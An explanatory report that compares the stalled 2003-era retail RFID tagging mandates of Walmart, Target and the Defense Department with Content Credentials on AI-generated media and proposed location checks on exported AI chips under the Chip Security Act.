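# Lessons from failed retail tagging mandates for AI content and AI chip provenance rules

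## How retail tags, signed media records and chip location checks work

A tagging mandate is an order by a powerful buyer or a government that other parties attach a machine-readable identifier to what they make or ship. The buyer or government wants to know where goods are or where they came from, and cannot easily tell by looking. Walmart issued the best-known mandate in June 2003, when it told its hundred largest suppliers to put radio tags on pallets and cases. That mandate had largely lapsed by 2009, but radio tags later took hold in retail, mainly on individual items of clothing.

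Policies for AI-generated media and AI chips now both rely on technical checks. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-detectable form. This duty has applied to older systems as well as new ones since 2 December 2026, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026). The Act names no technique, but a leading candidate is a signed record of origin that travels with the file. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, and a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check that exported chips have not gone to forbidden countries. Legislators were still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act in mid-November 2026, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security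 Act* (Rehman, 2026).

### Radio tags in retail

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a small chip with an antenna, thin enough to fit inside a paper label. Retailers' tags have no battery. They draw power from the signal of a reader, a radio transmitter and receiver that is handheld or fixed beside a doorway, and send back the number stored in their memory. Radio waves pass through cardboard, so nobody has to open the carton or turn the label towards the reader, and one reader can scan many tags in a single pass.

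The number follows a format that GS1, the body behind the barcode system, calls the Electronic Product Code. Nextwaves' *EPC encoding*, a vendor's manual, gives the example of a tag whose 96 bits are 3034257BF7194E4000001A85 in hexadecimal. The first 8 bits identify the format. The next 6 give the packaging level and mark where the maker's number ends and the product's begins. The following 44 bits hold those two numbers, which software can use to rebuild the 14-digit product number 80614141123458. The last 38 bits hold a serial number, here 6789. That length allows about 275 billion serial numbers for each product, enough to give every pair of the same jeans its own.

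The barcode on a bottle of water, by contrast, carries only the product number, which is the same on every bottle of that water. Two identical bottles with tags would have different numbers, as rfid-me's *EPC Encoding* points out. Some barcodes on logistics labels also carry serial numbers, including the GS1-128 type listed in GS1 Egypt's *Standards for capturing information*. A scanner needs a clear view of a barcode to read it, so a worker has to point a scanner at each one, and a barcode record exists only for the moments when someone did. Tags use the same product and shipping numbers as barcodes, according to GS1 New Zealand's *Radio Frequency Identification (RFID)*, so numbering was no great obstacle for suppliers.

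A tag's placement determines what a retailer can learn from it. Suppose a factory packs 24 pairs of jeans in each carton and 20 cartons on each pallet.

With pallet tagging, one number identifies a pallet of 480 pairs. A reader at the distribution centre door records that the pallet has arrived, but the retailer knows what is on it only from the supplier's shipping notice. The reading would be the same if two cartons had fallen off on the way.

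With case tagging, each of the 20 cartons has a number. A reader over the door between a shop's back room and its sales floor can record which cartons went out, and a missing carton shows up as a missing number. But the tag identifies only the carton, so once an employee opens it, hangs up ten pairs and returns the rest to the back room, nobody can tell from the tag how many pairs are on sale.

With item tagging, every pair has its own number, so an employee can walk the floor with a handheld reader and count the stock by size. Only tagging at this level lets the shop check whether a shopper's size is on the shelf. GS1's *Tagging products with EPC-enabled RFID at source* describes such readings as more accurate and much faster than barcode scans.

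Walmart's tagging mandate covered pallets and cases. In *Walmart Tries RFID Again* (2022), RFID Journal founder Mark Roberti recalls some suppliers complaining that pallets stayed in the warehouse and cases in the back of the store while shelves ran low. A pallet or case tag can show a retailer that this is happening, but someone still has to move the carton.

### Signed records on AI-made media

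Content Credentials are the media counterpart of the retail tag. They are signed records that software attaches to images, video, audio and documents to show their provenance, meaning where a file came from and what was done to it. The record for one file is called its manifest. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, writes the open standard for these records.

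Google's and OpenAI's image generators attach Content Credentials to the pictures they make. Before handing over a file, the generator writes a manifest containing a list of assertions: which tool made the picture, what the tool did and, in a field for the type of source, that the picture came from AI. The manifest also includes a hash, a short number computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. The generator then signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. A certificate links the public key to a known product, and C2PA vets products before putting them on its official trust list.

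The user then crops and brightens the picture, which changes its contents, so the old hash no longer matches. A program that supports the standard, such as Adobe's Photoshop, records the edits in a new manifest, keeps the earlier history and signs again. A program without that support may discard the old manifest or leave it in place even though it no longer matches the picture.

A newspaper that publishes the picture can add its own name to the record. The IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* that only tools may now sign the manifest itself, and that a publisher signs an identity statement inside it with a second certificate. The IPTC also advises newsrooms to delete all earlier manifests when they publish and attach a new one, since the old ones may reveal a source's location. A valid manifest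 can therefore omit part of a picture's history for legitimate reasons.

When a user uploads a file, TikTok checks it for a manifest and labels the post if the manifest declares AI. LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid credentials, and readers can click it to see the tool and the certificate's owner. But the copy LinkedIn displays no longer contains the manifest, so readers who download it cannot check its credentials. This loss is called stripping, and it can happen whenever a file is uploaded, re-encoded or copied, whether or not anyone intends it.

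A viewer who wonders whether the flood happened does not see the signed record by default. She needs a platform that shows the pin or a browser extension, or she has to load the file into a checking tool such as the IPTC's Origin Verify. The checking software recomputes the hash, tests the signature, looks up the certificate and displays the assertions.

If every test passes, the viewer knows that the holder of a particular certificate signed these assertions and that neither the assertions nor the picture has changed since. This ties the picture to a company that must answer for its statement. The tests can also reveal later changes to the file, but not whether the person who made them meant any harm.

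A signature identifies who made the assertions in a manifest but does not make them true. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, describes the metadata as claims by an entity that verifiably signs them, and warns that the scheme works only if people have confidence in the information itself. A picture can mislead even when every assertion in its manifest is correct, as when someone uses a camera that signs its photographs to photograph a poster of a fake flood. The checking software reads what the signer wrote and does not test for AI.

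A missing manifest is harder to interpret. The IPTC hopes that it will one day be enough to signal that a file may not be trustworthy. The NSA says that absence should not by itself lower trust, because people leave provenance out for privacy, for commercial reasons or because their equipment cannot record it. For now the NSA's position is stronger. If nine in ten genuine photographs and nine in ten fakes arrive without a manifest, its absence does not help a viewer tell them apart. The IPTC's hope becomes reasonable only when most genuine files both receive a manifest and keep it through every copy, and the pictures stripped of their manifests on LinkedIn show one of the obstacles.

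The hash in the manifest is a hard binding, which fails as soon as the file's contents change. The standard also includes soft bindings, which are watermarks or fingerprints that can match a file to a manifest it has lost. A watermark is a hidden pattern that software adds to the pixels or sound, and it carries a key to a stored copy of the manifest. Software calculates a fingerprint from the picture's visible features, without changing the file, and searches a registry for a near match. Google puts both a manifest and its own watermark, SynthID, on images from its Gemini model.

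Each kind of soft binding has a drawback. A generator must embed a watermark before release, and an attacker can remove it. Fingerprints also work on old archives, but each search risks matching the wrong file, and the risk grows with the size of the registry. Kazempourradi and colleagues say a registry of millions can tolerate at most one false match per ten million comparisons. Even at that rate, a search through ten million entries produces one false match on average. A false match attaches another file's history to the picture, which may be worse than no history.

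### Location checks on exported AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022 to keep a technological lead over China and limit military uses there. The rules cover data centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, but not ordinary gaming cards. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 100,000 restricted chips into China in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Depending on the assumptions, the estimate ranges from tens of thousands to a million.

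Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a country or user it was not licensed for, usually after a lawful sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes how a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The investigative non-profit C4ADS (2026) found that diversion was still happening in September 2026, through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer had been indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

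Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a commentary by Carlo Caro.

Chip location verification means checking, by signal, software report or inspection, that an exported AI chip is at the location stated on its licence. The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of check to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls. The version proposed in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let the department vary the required checks by region and company. The main options are inspection, a statement by the owner and a timed signal. The July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip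 Security Act* (2025) added a catch-all for any other method that could establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

In an inspection, somebody goes to the data centre named in the licence and counts the chips. This is the most direct check and the most laborious. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends it for high-risk exports rather than routinely. The paper discusses video walkthroughs as a cheaper substitute, but a dishonest owner could stage them or fake them with AI. The bill refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment off the site beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also come unannounced. An inspection also gives little evidence of where the chips will be a month later.

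An owner's statement, or attestation, is a periodic written confirmation that all the chips are accounted for. Huizenga's text accepts one from a company headquartered in the United States, from its subsidiary, or from another entity that the Commerce Secretary finds reliable. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Monitoring software can supply the facts behind such a statement. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers follow their chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Like a signed manifest, the statement identifies who made the claim and exposes that company to penalties if the claim is false.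 It therefore suits a large cloud company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it would not deter a shell company that plans to vanish from signing a false one.

A timed signal, or ping, can show how far away a chip could be, because nothing travels faster than light. To check a chip that should be in Malaysia, a landmark server, which is a computer at a known location that the regulator trusts, sends it a message. The chip identifies itself by signing its reply with a secret key stored on the silicon, and the server times the round trip. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, or about 200 in optical fibre. A reply after 4 milliseconds must have come from at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal had to go out and back. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 5,000 ÷ 300, or nearly 17 milliseconds. *AI compute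 governance verifying AI chip location* gives the general rule that a genuine reply came from the permitted side of a controlled border if it arrives in less time than light would take to travel from the landmark to the border and back.

A fast reply to a ping shows that a chip is near the server that sent it, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is only a reason to investigate further, since network congestion or a deliberate delay can make a nearby chip look distant. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip could extract its key, and a machine in Malaysia could then reply in place of a chip in China. Satellite positioning would not help, since its signals often fail to penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to forge.

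*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads, would be the most robust and feasible arrangement. It also judges that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. One shortcoming is that a chip responds to pings only when it is running and connected, so pings cannot locate it while it is being shipped or stored. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* describes how American authorities have hidden tracking devices, similar to pallet tags, in selected shipments under investigation.

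### The parts in common

The systems for tagging jeans, pictures and processors have the same four parts. Someone attaches the tag. Intermediaries then pass the tagged item along, with its tag, until someone reads the tag. Finally, someone acts on the reading.

| Part | Retail tags | Content Credentials | Chip location verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches the tag | Supplier or factory | Image generator, editing program or camera | Chip designer, who puts the key on the chip and writes the software that answers pings |
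| Carries it | Hauliers, distribution centres, back rooms | Editing programs, publishers' systems, platforms | Distributors, server makers, and neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) |
| Reads it | Reader at a door, employee with a handheld reader | Platform at upload, viewer with a checking tool | Operator of the landmark servers, inspector |
| Acts on the reading | Employee who refills the shelf | Platform that applies a label, viewer who decides what to believe | BIS, which opens an investigation |

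People have to act on the information these systems provide, for example by restocking a shelf or removing a misleading picture that has a valid signature. Huizenga's amendment states that it does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, so a chip found in the wrong country would keep working until someone intervened.

The four parts also depend on one another in sequence. A supplier can tag every carton perfectly and still waste the money if a haulier tears off the labels, no door has a reader, or nobody looks at the data. Anyone who has to write or judge a rule on AI media or AI chips therefore has reason to ask which of these parts failed in retail after 2003, and whether Content Credentials and chip location verification share the weakness.

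## What happened to the retail tagging mandates, 2003 to 2026

Other large American retailers and the US Defense Department copied Walmart's order for tags on pallets and cases, and the Defense Department did not repeal its own until 2022. Tags on individual items have a better record, and since 2022 Walmart has extended them from clothing to toys, electronics, hardware and other goods.

### Walmart's order for pallets and cases

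Linda Dillman, Walmart's chief information officer, announced the tagging order to its hundred largest suppliers at a retail conference in Chicago in June 2003, with a deadline of 1 January 2005. Those suppliers shipped about a billion cases a year to Walmart, and Dillman expected to eventually track all of them, according to RFID Journal's *Wal-Mart Draws Line in the Sand* (2003). MHL News' *Wal-Mart Takes the Lead in Driving RFID Through the Supply Chain* described a five-year path from tagging pallets to tagging cases and then single items, and Dillman challenged tag makers to cut prices to 25 cents for pallets and cases and 5 cents for items.

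Over the following months Walmart extended the mandate to more suppliers but limited where it would first apply. In August a spokesman said that every supplier would be tagging by the end of 2006 (RFID Journal, *Wal-Mart Expands RFID Mandate*, 2003). In November, at a meeting in Arkansas attended by about 120 companies, Walmart told its top suppliers that it expected to track every pallet and case from the first hundred by the end of 2005, hoped to do the same for all its American suppliers a year later, and would then take the system abroad (RFID Journal, *Wal-Mart Details RFID Requirement*, 2003). But the January 2005 deadline would now apply only to goods bound for three distribution centres in Texas (Gilmore, *RFID in the Supply Chain*, 2018). Gilmore edits the trade publication Supply Chain Digest, and his timeline is the fullest dated account of the programme. Walmart had roughly 130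 distribution centres in 2007, so the first phase covered about one in forty.

Walmart began a trial in April 2004 at one distribution centre in Sanger, Texas. Eight suppliers, including Procter & Gamble, Kraft and Hewlett-Packard, each tagged a small number of products for seven stores. In June Walmart gave the next 200 suppliers a deadline of January 2006. It expected to have the technology running in up to 13 distribution centres and 600 stores by the end of 2005.

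The first deadline slipped by about a month because some suppliers had ordered their tags too late (Schuman, 2004, *Wal-Mart Gives Suppliers RFID Holiday Gift*). Many of the top 100 suppliers then shipped some tagged products to Texas, and 37 more companies had volunteered to join them. By Gilmore's account, relatively few of the next 200 suppliers tagged in any meaningful way when their deadline arrived. Walmart's own count was more generous, with about 600 of its 61,000 suppliers tagging some of what they shipped by October 2007.

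Walmart had radio-tag readers in more than 500 stores by October 2005 and in about 1,300, including Sam's Club warehouse stores, by October 2008, according to RFID Journal's *Wal-Mart, DOD Point to Sustained Progress* (2008). The number of equipped distribution centres stalled at five, although the company had hoped to equip as many as 12 by January 2006, according to Baseline's *Wal-Mart’s Faltering RFID Initiative*. The number of stores with readers is a poor guide to how many cartons carried tags. In 2008 a spokesman told Supermarket News that radio tags would replace the barcode, but acknowledged that far less than 75 per cent of volume carried them.

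In April 2006 Dillman moved to human resources. Rollin Ford, previously the head of logistics, succeeded her and was much less vocal about tags. Gilmore says the programme effectively ended that year, after Walmart and its suppliers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The change of strategy and Procter & Gamble's exit

Walmart denied any retreat. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2007 that the programme was losing momentum, Ford wrote a rebuttal, and executives from Campbell's Soup and Smucker's backed him. Sara Lee's chief information officer said at about the same time that the technology did not make sense at its current cost and performance.

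In October 2007 Walmart replaced its plan to tag everything with three narrower projects, described in RFID Journal's *Wal-Mart, Sam's Club Push RFID Further Along* (2007). Sam's Club asked 700 suppliers to tag pallets bound for its distribution centre in DeSoto, Texas. In the stores, readers on forklifts would match each pallet to a tag on the shelving. Walmart also asked suppliers to tag goods for weekly promotions. It put tags in the floor at prominent spots such as the ends of aisles, and an employee walking past with a handheld reader would get an alert if the advertised goods were missing. The third project asked every maker of air fresheners to tag the cases and pallets it sent to the pilot stores, to see whether sales of the whole category would rise.

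These projects started from a task that someone on site already had to do, but the promotional one still depended on an employee fetching the display from the back room. In February 2009 Procter & Gamble, which had worked on tags for nearly ten years, told its contract manufacturers to immediately stop tagging displays for Walmart. Its spokesman said the company had finished validating the idea, and that lasting benefits required a commitment to use the data to change business processes. A contract manufacturer told RFID Journal anonymously that Procter & Gamble was paying for tags and Walmart's staff were not acting on them (*Procter & Gamble Halts Tagging of Promotional Displays*, 2009).

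A Procter & Gamble employee gave the same magazine a different explanation for *Reading P&G's Tea Leaves* (2009), saying that the display project had its own budget and the money had run out. A competitor guessed that Walmart had quietly agreed to the exit. The anonymous manufacturer's account fits best with Procter & Gamble's official wording, which made the same complaint politely. Procter & Gamble ended only the display project and kept tagging cases of some products, though later retellings often describe its decision as a complete withdrawal.

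### The orders from other retailers and the Defense Department

Target followed Walmart in February 2004. It told its top suppliers to tag pallets and cases for selected distribution centres from late spring 2005 and wanted all suppliers tagging by spring 2007 (RFID Journal, *Target Issues RFID Mandate*, 2004). Two weeks later Albertsons, then the country's second-largest food and drug retailer, gave its top 100 suppliers until April 2005 (RFID Journal, *Albertsons Announces Mandate*, 2004). The electronics chain Best Buy set dates of January 2006 and May 2007 for its major suppliers (Schuman, *Best Buy Taking Baby Steps to Full RFID*, 2004).

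In July 2005 the logistics magazine DC Velocity noted that no retailer had issued a mandate in the eleven months since Best Buy's. Home Depot and Lowe's, which many had expected to be next, were holding back, and J.C. Penney openly planned to let Walmart and Target do the hard work first. Many companies were waiting for tags built to a second-generation standard, Gen 2, which were expected to perform better.

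The three retailers did not publicly cancel their mandates. A consultant to a large supplier told Schuman (2006), in *The RFID Hype Effect*, that retailers stopped asking about tags around the summer of 2005. This account comes from one anonymous source, but the later record is consistent with it. Mark Roberti of RFID Journal wrote in 2022 that no retailer besides Walmart had issued a mandate, although his own magazine had reported Target's and Albertsons' mandates in 2004. His error suggests that those mandates left little trace.

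In Europe, the German group Metro started its tagging program in November 2004 with 20 suppliers, behind its own schedule, and pushed its target of 100 suppliers back to the end of 2005, according to a timeline in Supply Chain Digest. It later told all its suppliers to tag pallets for about 180 locations by 1 October, according to eWeek's *Metro Finds RFID Accuracy Not a Problem*. Metro tagged only pallets at first and, like Britain's Tesco, put off case tagging until Gen 2 tags arrived, as eWeek reported in *Item-Level RFID Tested in Europe, but Cases Await*.

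The Defense Department's order lasted longest. The department announced it in 2003 and wrote it into procurement rules in September 2005. Contractors had to tag cases and loaded pallets of rations, clothing, tools and repair parts going to two depots, and to send a shipping notice linking each tag to its contents. An early plan would have added labels to individual items from January 2007, according to Packaging Digest's *RFID for the Department of Defense*, but the department's own summary of its rules lists only cases and pallets.

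Compliance was patchy. In 2008 the department's inspector general found that 23 of 220 supply contracts lacked the tagging clause. The official in charge, Alan Estevez, replied that 90 per cent had it and that monthly tag reads had grown by 40 per cent in a year. In 2011 the department extended the tagging requirement to many more sites.

It then abolished the duty on 28 October 2022. The notice in the Federal Register (2022) cites "the use of more cost-effective technologies" but doesn't name them. The department estimated that contractors had been sending nearly 20 million of the linked notices a year. It continued to use the tags in its own logistics after dropping the requirement for suppliers. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DLA News Archive* shows staff using them on pallets of medical supplies in June 2025.

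Every order that lapsed or was repealed covered pallets and cases. One of them, the 2008 Sam's Club order, also covered single items, but Sam's Club withdrew that part before any supplier had to comply.

### The move to single items

In January 2008, Sam's Club sent its suppliers a schedule for tagging pallets, then cases, then every "sellable unit", meaning the package a shopper buys, which at a warehouse store is often a multipack. Unit tagging would start with goods for the DeSoto distribution centre by the end of October 2009 and cover the other centres a year later. RFID Journal's *Sam’s Club Wants Item-Level RFID Tagging by 2010* (2008) reported that the chain made no allowance for cheap or low-margin goods, and that suppliers who missed the pallet deadline would pay a fee.

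A year later Sam's Club sent another letter, which made case tags optional, cut the pallet fee to 12 cents and put the timetable for unit tags under review. According to RFID Journal's *Sam’s Club Letter Outlines Changes to RFID Requirements* (2009), the chain said it dropped the case requirement because unit tags would bring more benefit. Yet it was postponing unit tags too. Its later item-tag requirement was much narrower. The *SamsClub RFID Playbook* (2023) covers clothing and household textiles.

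Walmart made the same change in its main stores. From 1 August 2010 it put removable tags on men's jeans, socks and underwear so that staff could find missing sizes quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Wal-Mart to roll out smart tags on men's basics* (2010). RFID Journal's *Wal-Mart Relaunches EPC RFID Effort, Starting With Men’s Jeans and Basics* (2010) reported that it chose goods that come in many variants. One style of jeans in ten waist sizes, four lengths and three colours makes 120 different products, so a shop can have a full rack and still lack the pair a customer wants, which rarely happens with goods like toothpaste.

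The programme spread quietly. By September 2012 Roberti had heard that it included some car parts, although he noted in *What Does Walmart Track Via RFID?* (2012) that Walmart had not announced this. In 2013 Round Rock Research, a patent company, sued Walmart and other users of the tags for infringement. According to Roberti, who cites unnamed sources, an outside lawyer advised Walmart to stop using the technology, and management did so despite fierce objections inside the company. Tag suppliers later licensed the patents. *Walmart Spearheads RFID, Again* (NH, 2022) gives a milder version, in which Walmart began to phase out some of its tagging. Both accounts attribute the change to the lawsuit, and neither suggests that the tags had failed in the stores.

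J.C. Penney's plan failed for a different reason. By 2011 the department store chain had tags on three categories of goods in all 1,100 of its American stores, according to Supply Chain Digest. In July 2012 its new chief executive, Ron Johnson, who had built Apple's shops, promised tags on all merchandise by 1 February 2013. SupplyChainBrain's *JCPenney Plans to Use RFID to go Cash-Wrap Free by 2014* (2012) reported that he wanted to abolish the checkout counter by the end of 2013 and let customers check themselves out using the tags.

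On 21 January 2013, eleven days before the deadline, Penney told suppliers that it wanted tags only on shoes, bras and some denim. Fashion jewellery also stayed in the programme, according to RFID Journal's *J.C. Penney Defers Its RFID Dreams* (2013). Johnson had also cut prices and ended sales events, and revenue had fallen by 23.1 per cent over nine months. RFID Journal's *J.C. Penney Pauses RFID Efforts* reported that the tags had been improving the accuracy of Penney's stock records. The cutback is therefore evidence against the scale and timing of Johnson's plan, but only weak evidence against item tagging.

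Macy's went more slowly, starting in 2009 with a single Bloomingdale's store in Manhattan, where it tagged nearly everything and counted the stock with readers. It then equipped all 850 of its stores, and in April 2014 it began asking many more suppliers to send goods already tagged. It wanted half of the vendors whose goods it regularly restocks to do so by the end of that summer. Bill Connell, who ran logistics for the company, told O'Connor (2014, *Can RFID save brick-and-mortar retailers after all?*) that staff could count stock once or twice a year with barcodes and up to 24 times with radio tags, which kept the records more than 90 per cent accurate. American Apparel was also rolling tags out to all its stores, and it had no outside suppliers to persuade because it controlled its own supply chain. Target, whose 2004 pallet order had achieved little, began using tags in more than 1,600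 stores in 2017.

Bill Hardgrave, who led tag research for Walmart and other retailers at the University of Arkansas until 2010, told O'Connor that with hindsight it seemed almost silly to have started in the supply chain. Many warehouses already made almost no errors, so there was little to improve. In shops, customers move things about, and nobody had good records of what was on the shelf.

### Walmart's return

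Walmart started again with clothing in 2020 and had tagged all of it by that December, according to NH. In January 2022 it told suppliers of home goods, toys, electronics and several other kinds of merchandise to tag every item by September. *Overview, Scope, and Benefits of the RFID Program*, Walmart's guide for suppliers, lists the main stages.

| In force from | Goods that must carry item tags |
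|---|---|
| 2020 | Clothing |
| September 2022 | Toys, sporting goods, kitchenware, home décor, bath and bedding, storage, furniture and luggage, electronics, mobile phones and accessories |
| February 2024 | Stationery, media and games, cameras, car goods, hardware, paint, garden goods, crafts, books |
| No date as of October 2025 | Health and beauty, pet supplies, non-prescription medicines, infant consumables, seasonal goods, live plants |

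The last row is less settled than the others. In an October draft rulebook, Walmart (2024) already listed personal care, beauty, pet, pharmacy and infant goods as in scope, but a year later the guide for suppliers still told makers of those goods that they didn't need to do anything yet. A likely reason for the delay is that the draft assigns approved tags to boxes and hanging cards, but for liquids, metal tins and wipes it mostly refers suppliers to the RFID Lab at Auburn University, which tests tags for the programme. Walmart still exempts greeting cards, goods that outside merchants sell through its website and goods that suppliers ship directly to customers.

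Fresh food is the newest addition. In October 2025, Walmart and the label maker Avery Dennison presented tags that work in damp refrigerated cases, so that staff can find food close to its expiry date, according to RFID Roundup's *Walmart Expands RFID Technology to Fresh Food Categories* (2025).

The price of a tag had changed most. In 2005 it was 20 cents or more. By 2022 it was 3 to 5 cents in large volumes, according to RFID Journal's *Walmart Recommits to RFID* (2022), so the industry had met the target Dillman set for items in 2003. Brendan Witcher, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said retailers had been waiting for a price of 3 or 4 cents. Suppliers were also better prepared, since many already tagged goods for other chains and the tag could go inside a price label they were printing anyway.

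Retailers had also found a new use for the readings, which was filling online orders that shoppers collect at a store. An employee has to find each item on site, and a wrong stock record can lead to a cancelled order. Sandeep Unni of the research firm Gartner attributed Walmart's renewed urgency to the jump in such orders after the pandemic. Macy's had given a similar reason in 2014, when it wanted its website to show each store's stock correctly, so the pandemic sped up a change that was already under way.

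Most of the evidence for the benefits comes from parties with an interest in them. Walmart's supplier guide claims "dramatic results" but gives no figures. RFID Journal cites research by the Auburn lab that tags raise the accuracy of stock records from around 60 per cent to about 99, but the lab works for the programme. The fresh-food account comes from a blog that repeats company statements. CYBRA's *Walmart RFID Mandate Guide* (2022), updated for 2026, says that the expansion continued through 2025 and beyond, but CYBRA is a vendor. So is atlasRFIDstore, whose *Walmart's RFID Mandate* says that Zara, Nordstrom and Lowe's have mandates too. The same page dates Walmart's first supplier mandate to 2010 instead of 2003, which is a reason to check its other claims. The supplier rules are better evidence that item tagging has lasted, since Walmart has extended them repeatedly and pays for the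 readers and staff training itself.

### Why the first orders stalled

People who watched the first programme fail blamed different things, and most of them were describing some part of it correctly.

Suppliers blamed cost. The research firm AMR estimated that a supplier would have to spend $13 million to $23 million to see a significant benefit, although GlobeSt's *Wal-Mart's RFID Day Passes* (2005) also reported a survey in which the first companies had spent just under $500,000 on average. In *RFId adoption in the FMCG supply chain*, Balocco, Miragliotta and colleagues (2011) studied the question for five years with the Italian branch of GS1. They concluded that retailers and suppliers of groceries and household goods had to agree on how to share the profits and be able to trust the readings.

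Industry analysts put more weight on immature technology. Paula Rosenblum of the Aberdeen Group said in 2006 that the standards were not ready and that suppliers would see no return without extensive collaboration from the retailer. Unni made a similar point about standards in 2022. Immature technology explains the slow start better than the end, because Walmart stopped accepting first-generation tags after June 2006, and the Gen 2 tags that many companies had waited for did not revive the order.

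A third group blamed Walmart itself. The *Wall Street Journal* cited slow progress inside the company, and the five equipped distribution centres support that explanation. Gilmore (2009), in *Perspectives on Wal-Mart’s RFID Timeline*, concluded that Walmart had overestimated its power to force change and had become trapped by its own publicity. Susan Rider, one of the practitioners who replied to him, thought Walmart had underestimated the cost of changing its own operations.

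In 2006, Schuman attributed the mandates' decline to waning interest among retailers. Suppliers had feared Walmart, but they also sold to its rivals, and they grew bolder when those rivals stopped pressing. This explains how the mandates faded, but not why retailers lost interest in something they expected to save them so much money.

Hardgrave answered that they had tagged the wrong thing. Nikki Baird, who had attended Walmart's early supplier meeting with a technology company, told Gilmore much the same in 2009, saying that the purpose was to prevent empty shelves and that pallets were the wrong place to begin. Balocco and colleagues partly disagree, arguing that tags on cases would allow a substantial redesign of the grocery supply chain. Later events favour Hardgrave and Baird. When Walmart returned to tagging, it required tags on items, and no large American retailer has revived a general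 mandate to tag pallets and cases. But tagging items is not enough, as Sam's Club and J.C. Penney showed when they tried to tag everything on a short timetable.

Tag prices connect his answer to the complaint about cost. In 2005 a 20-cent tag added less than a cent to the cost of each pair of jeans if it went on a carton of 24, but the full 20 cents if it went on every pair. Walmart began with the tags its suppliers could most easily afford, which gave its stores the least information about their shelves. Item tags became cheap enough for ordinary goods only later.

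## Work out who pays for the tag and who gains

Walmart's suppliers paid for the tags, but most of the expected savings were in Walmart's own stores. Anyone planning a similar mandate can spot such a mismatch in advance by listing every party that handles the tagged item. For each party, the list should include one-time spending on equipment and software, spending on each tag, and what the party earns or saves when somebody uses the readings. Adding these up shows whether the group as a whole would gain. If it would, the planner still has to work out how those who gain could repay those who pay.

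### What the suppliers spent

Before the first deadline, Forrester estimated that a typical supplier would spend about $9 million to comply, counting start-up and one year of maintenance. Tags would account for more than 80 per cent of that, or more than $7.2 million. Forrester advised suppliers to budget at least 40 cents per tag, and at that price $7.2 million buys 18 million tags. Readers, software, consultants and extra warehouse staff would account for the remaining sum of less than $1.8 million.

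Most suppliers spent far less. AMR found that each of the top 100 had spent $1 million to $3 million, enough for tags, readers and minimal software, but AMR thought they needed to spend at least $13 million to see a benefit. The Dallas firm Incucomm studied 137 suppliers in late 2004 and found median spending below $200,000, according to GlobeSt. The two firms may have counted different things, since Incucomm included only goods and services that suppliers bought.

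Incucomm also asked how the suppliers had complied. About 47 per cent had set up minimal systems with their own staff. Another 24 per cent had paid an outside company for programmed tags to "slap and ship", or stick on cartons shortly before they leave the warehouse. Only 20 per cent had hired firms to connect the tags to their other systems to any significant degree. Four companies had made essentially no effort.

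Slap and ship, or tagging goods at the warehouse door, was the cheapest way to meet Walmart's order, and Forrester thought it the most realistic choice for most suppliers. But tags added that late could not help a supplier follow goods through its own factory. Tagging at the factory could have done that, but Forrester estimated that it would cost more than $100 million in some cases. Kara Romanow of AMR said many suppliers were more convinced than ever that there was no return, and regarded their spending so far as throwaway.

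The price of a tag depended heavily on the size of the order. Gillette bought 500 million in early 2003 for what an executive called "well under ten cents" each, while a company with a small order might pay 40 cents or more, according to eWeek's *RFID*. Forrester suggested that Walmart help its suppliers form a buying consortium to get a better price. At the prices of the time, eWeek's rule of thumb was that tags made sense only on single items worth $15 or more. A 40-cent tag is 2.7 per cent of $15. By the same proportion, a 5-cent tag, the most expensive in the 2022 range, would make sense on items worth about $1.88 or more, which includes much of what Walmart sells.

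A few suppliers did report a return. The dairy company Daisy Brand volunteered early, tagged every pallet leaving its warehouses and halved the time it took to load a truck, according to ITBusiness.ca. Within five months it was running its whole stock system on the pallet tags. Its information systems director, Kevin Brown, said that a supplier that didn't use the tags in its own operations would take longer to recover its money.

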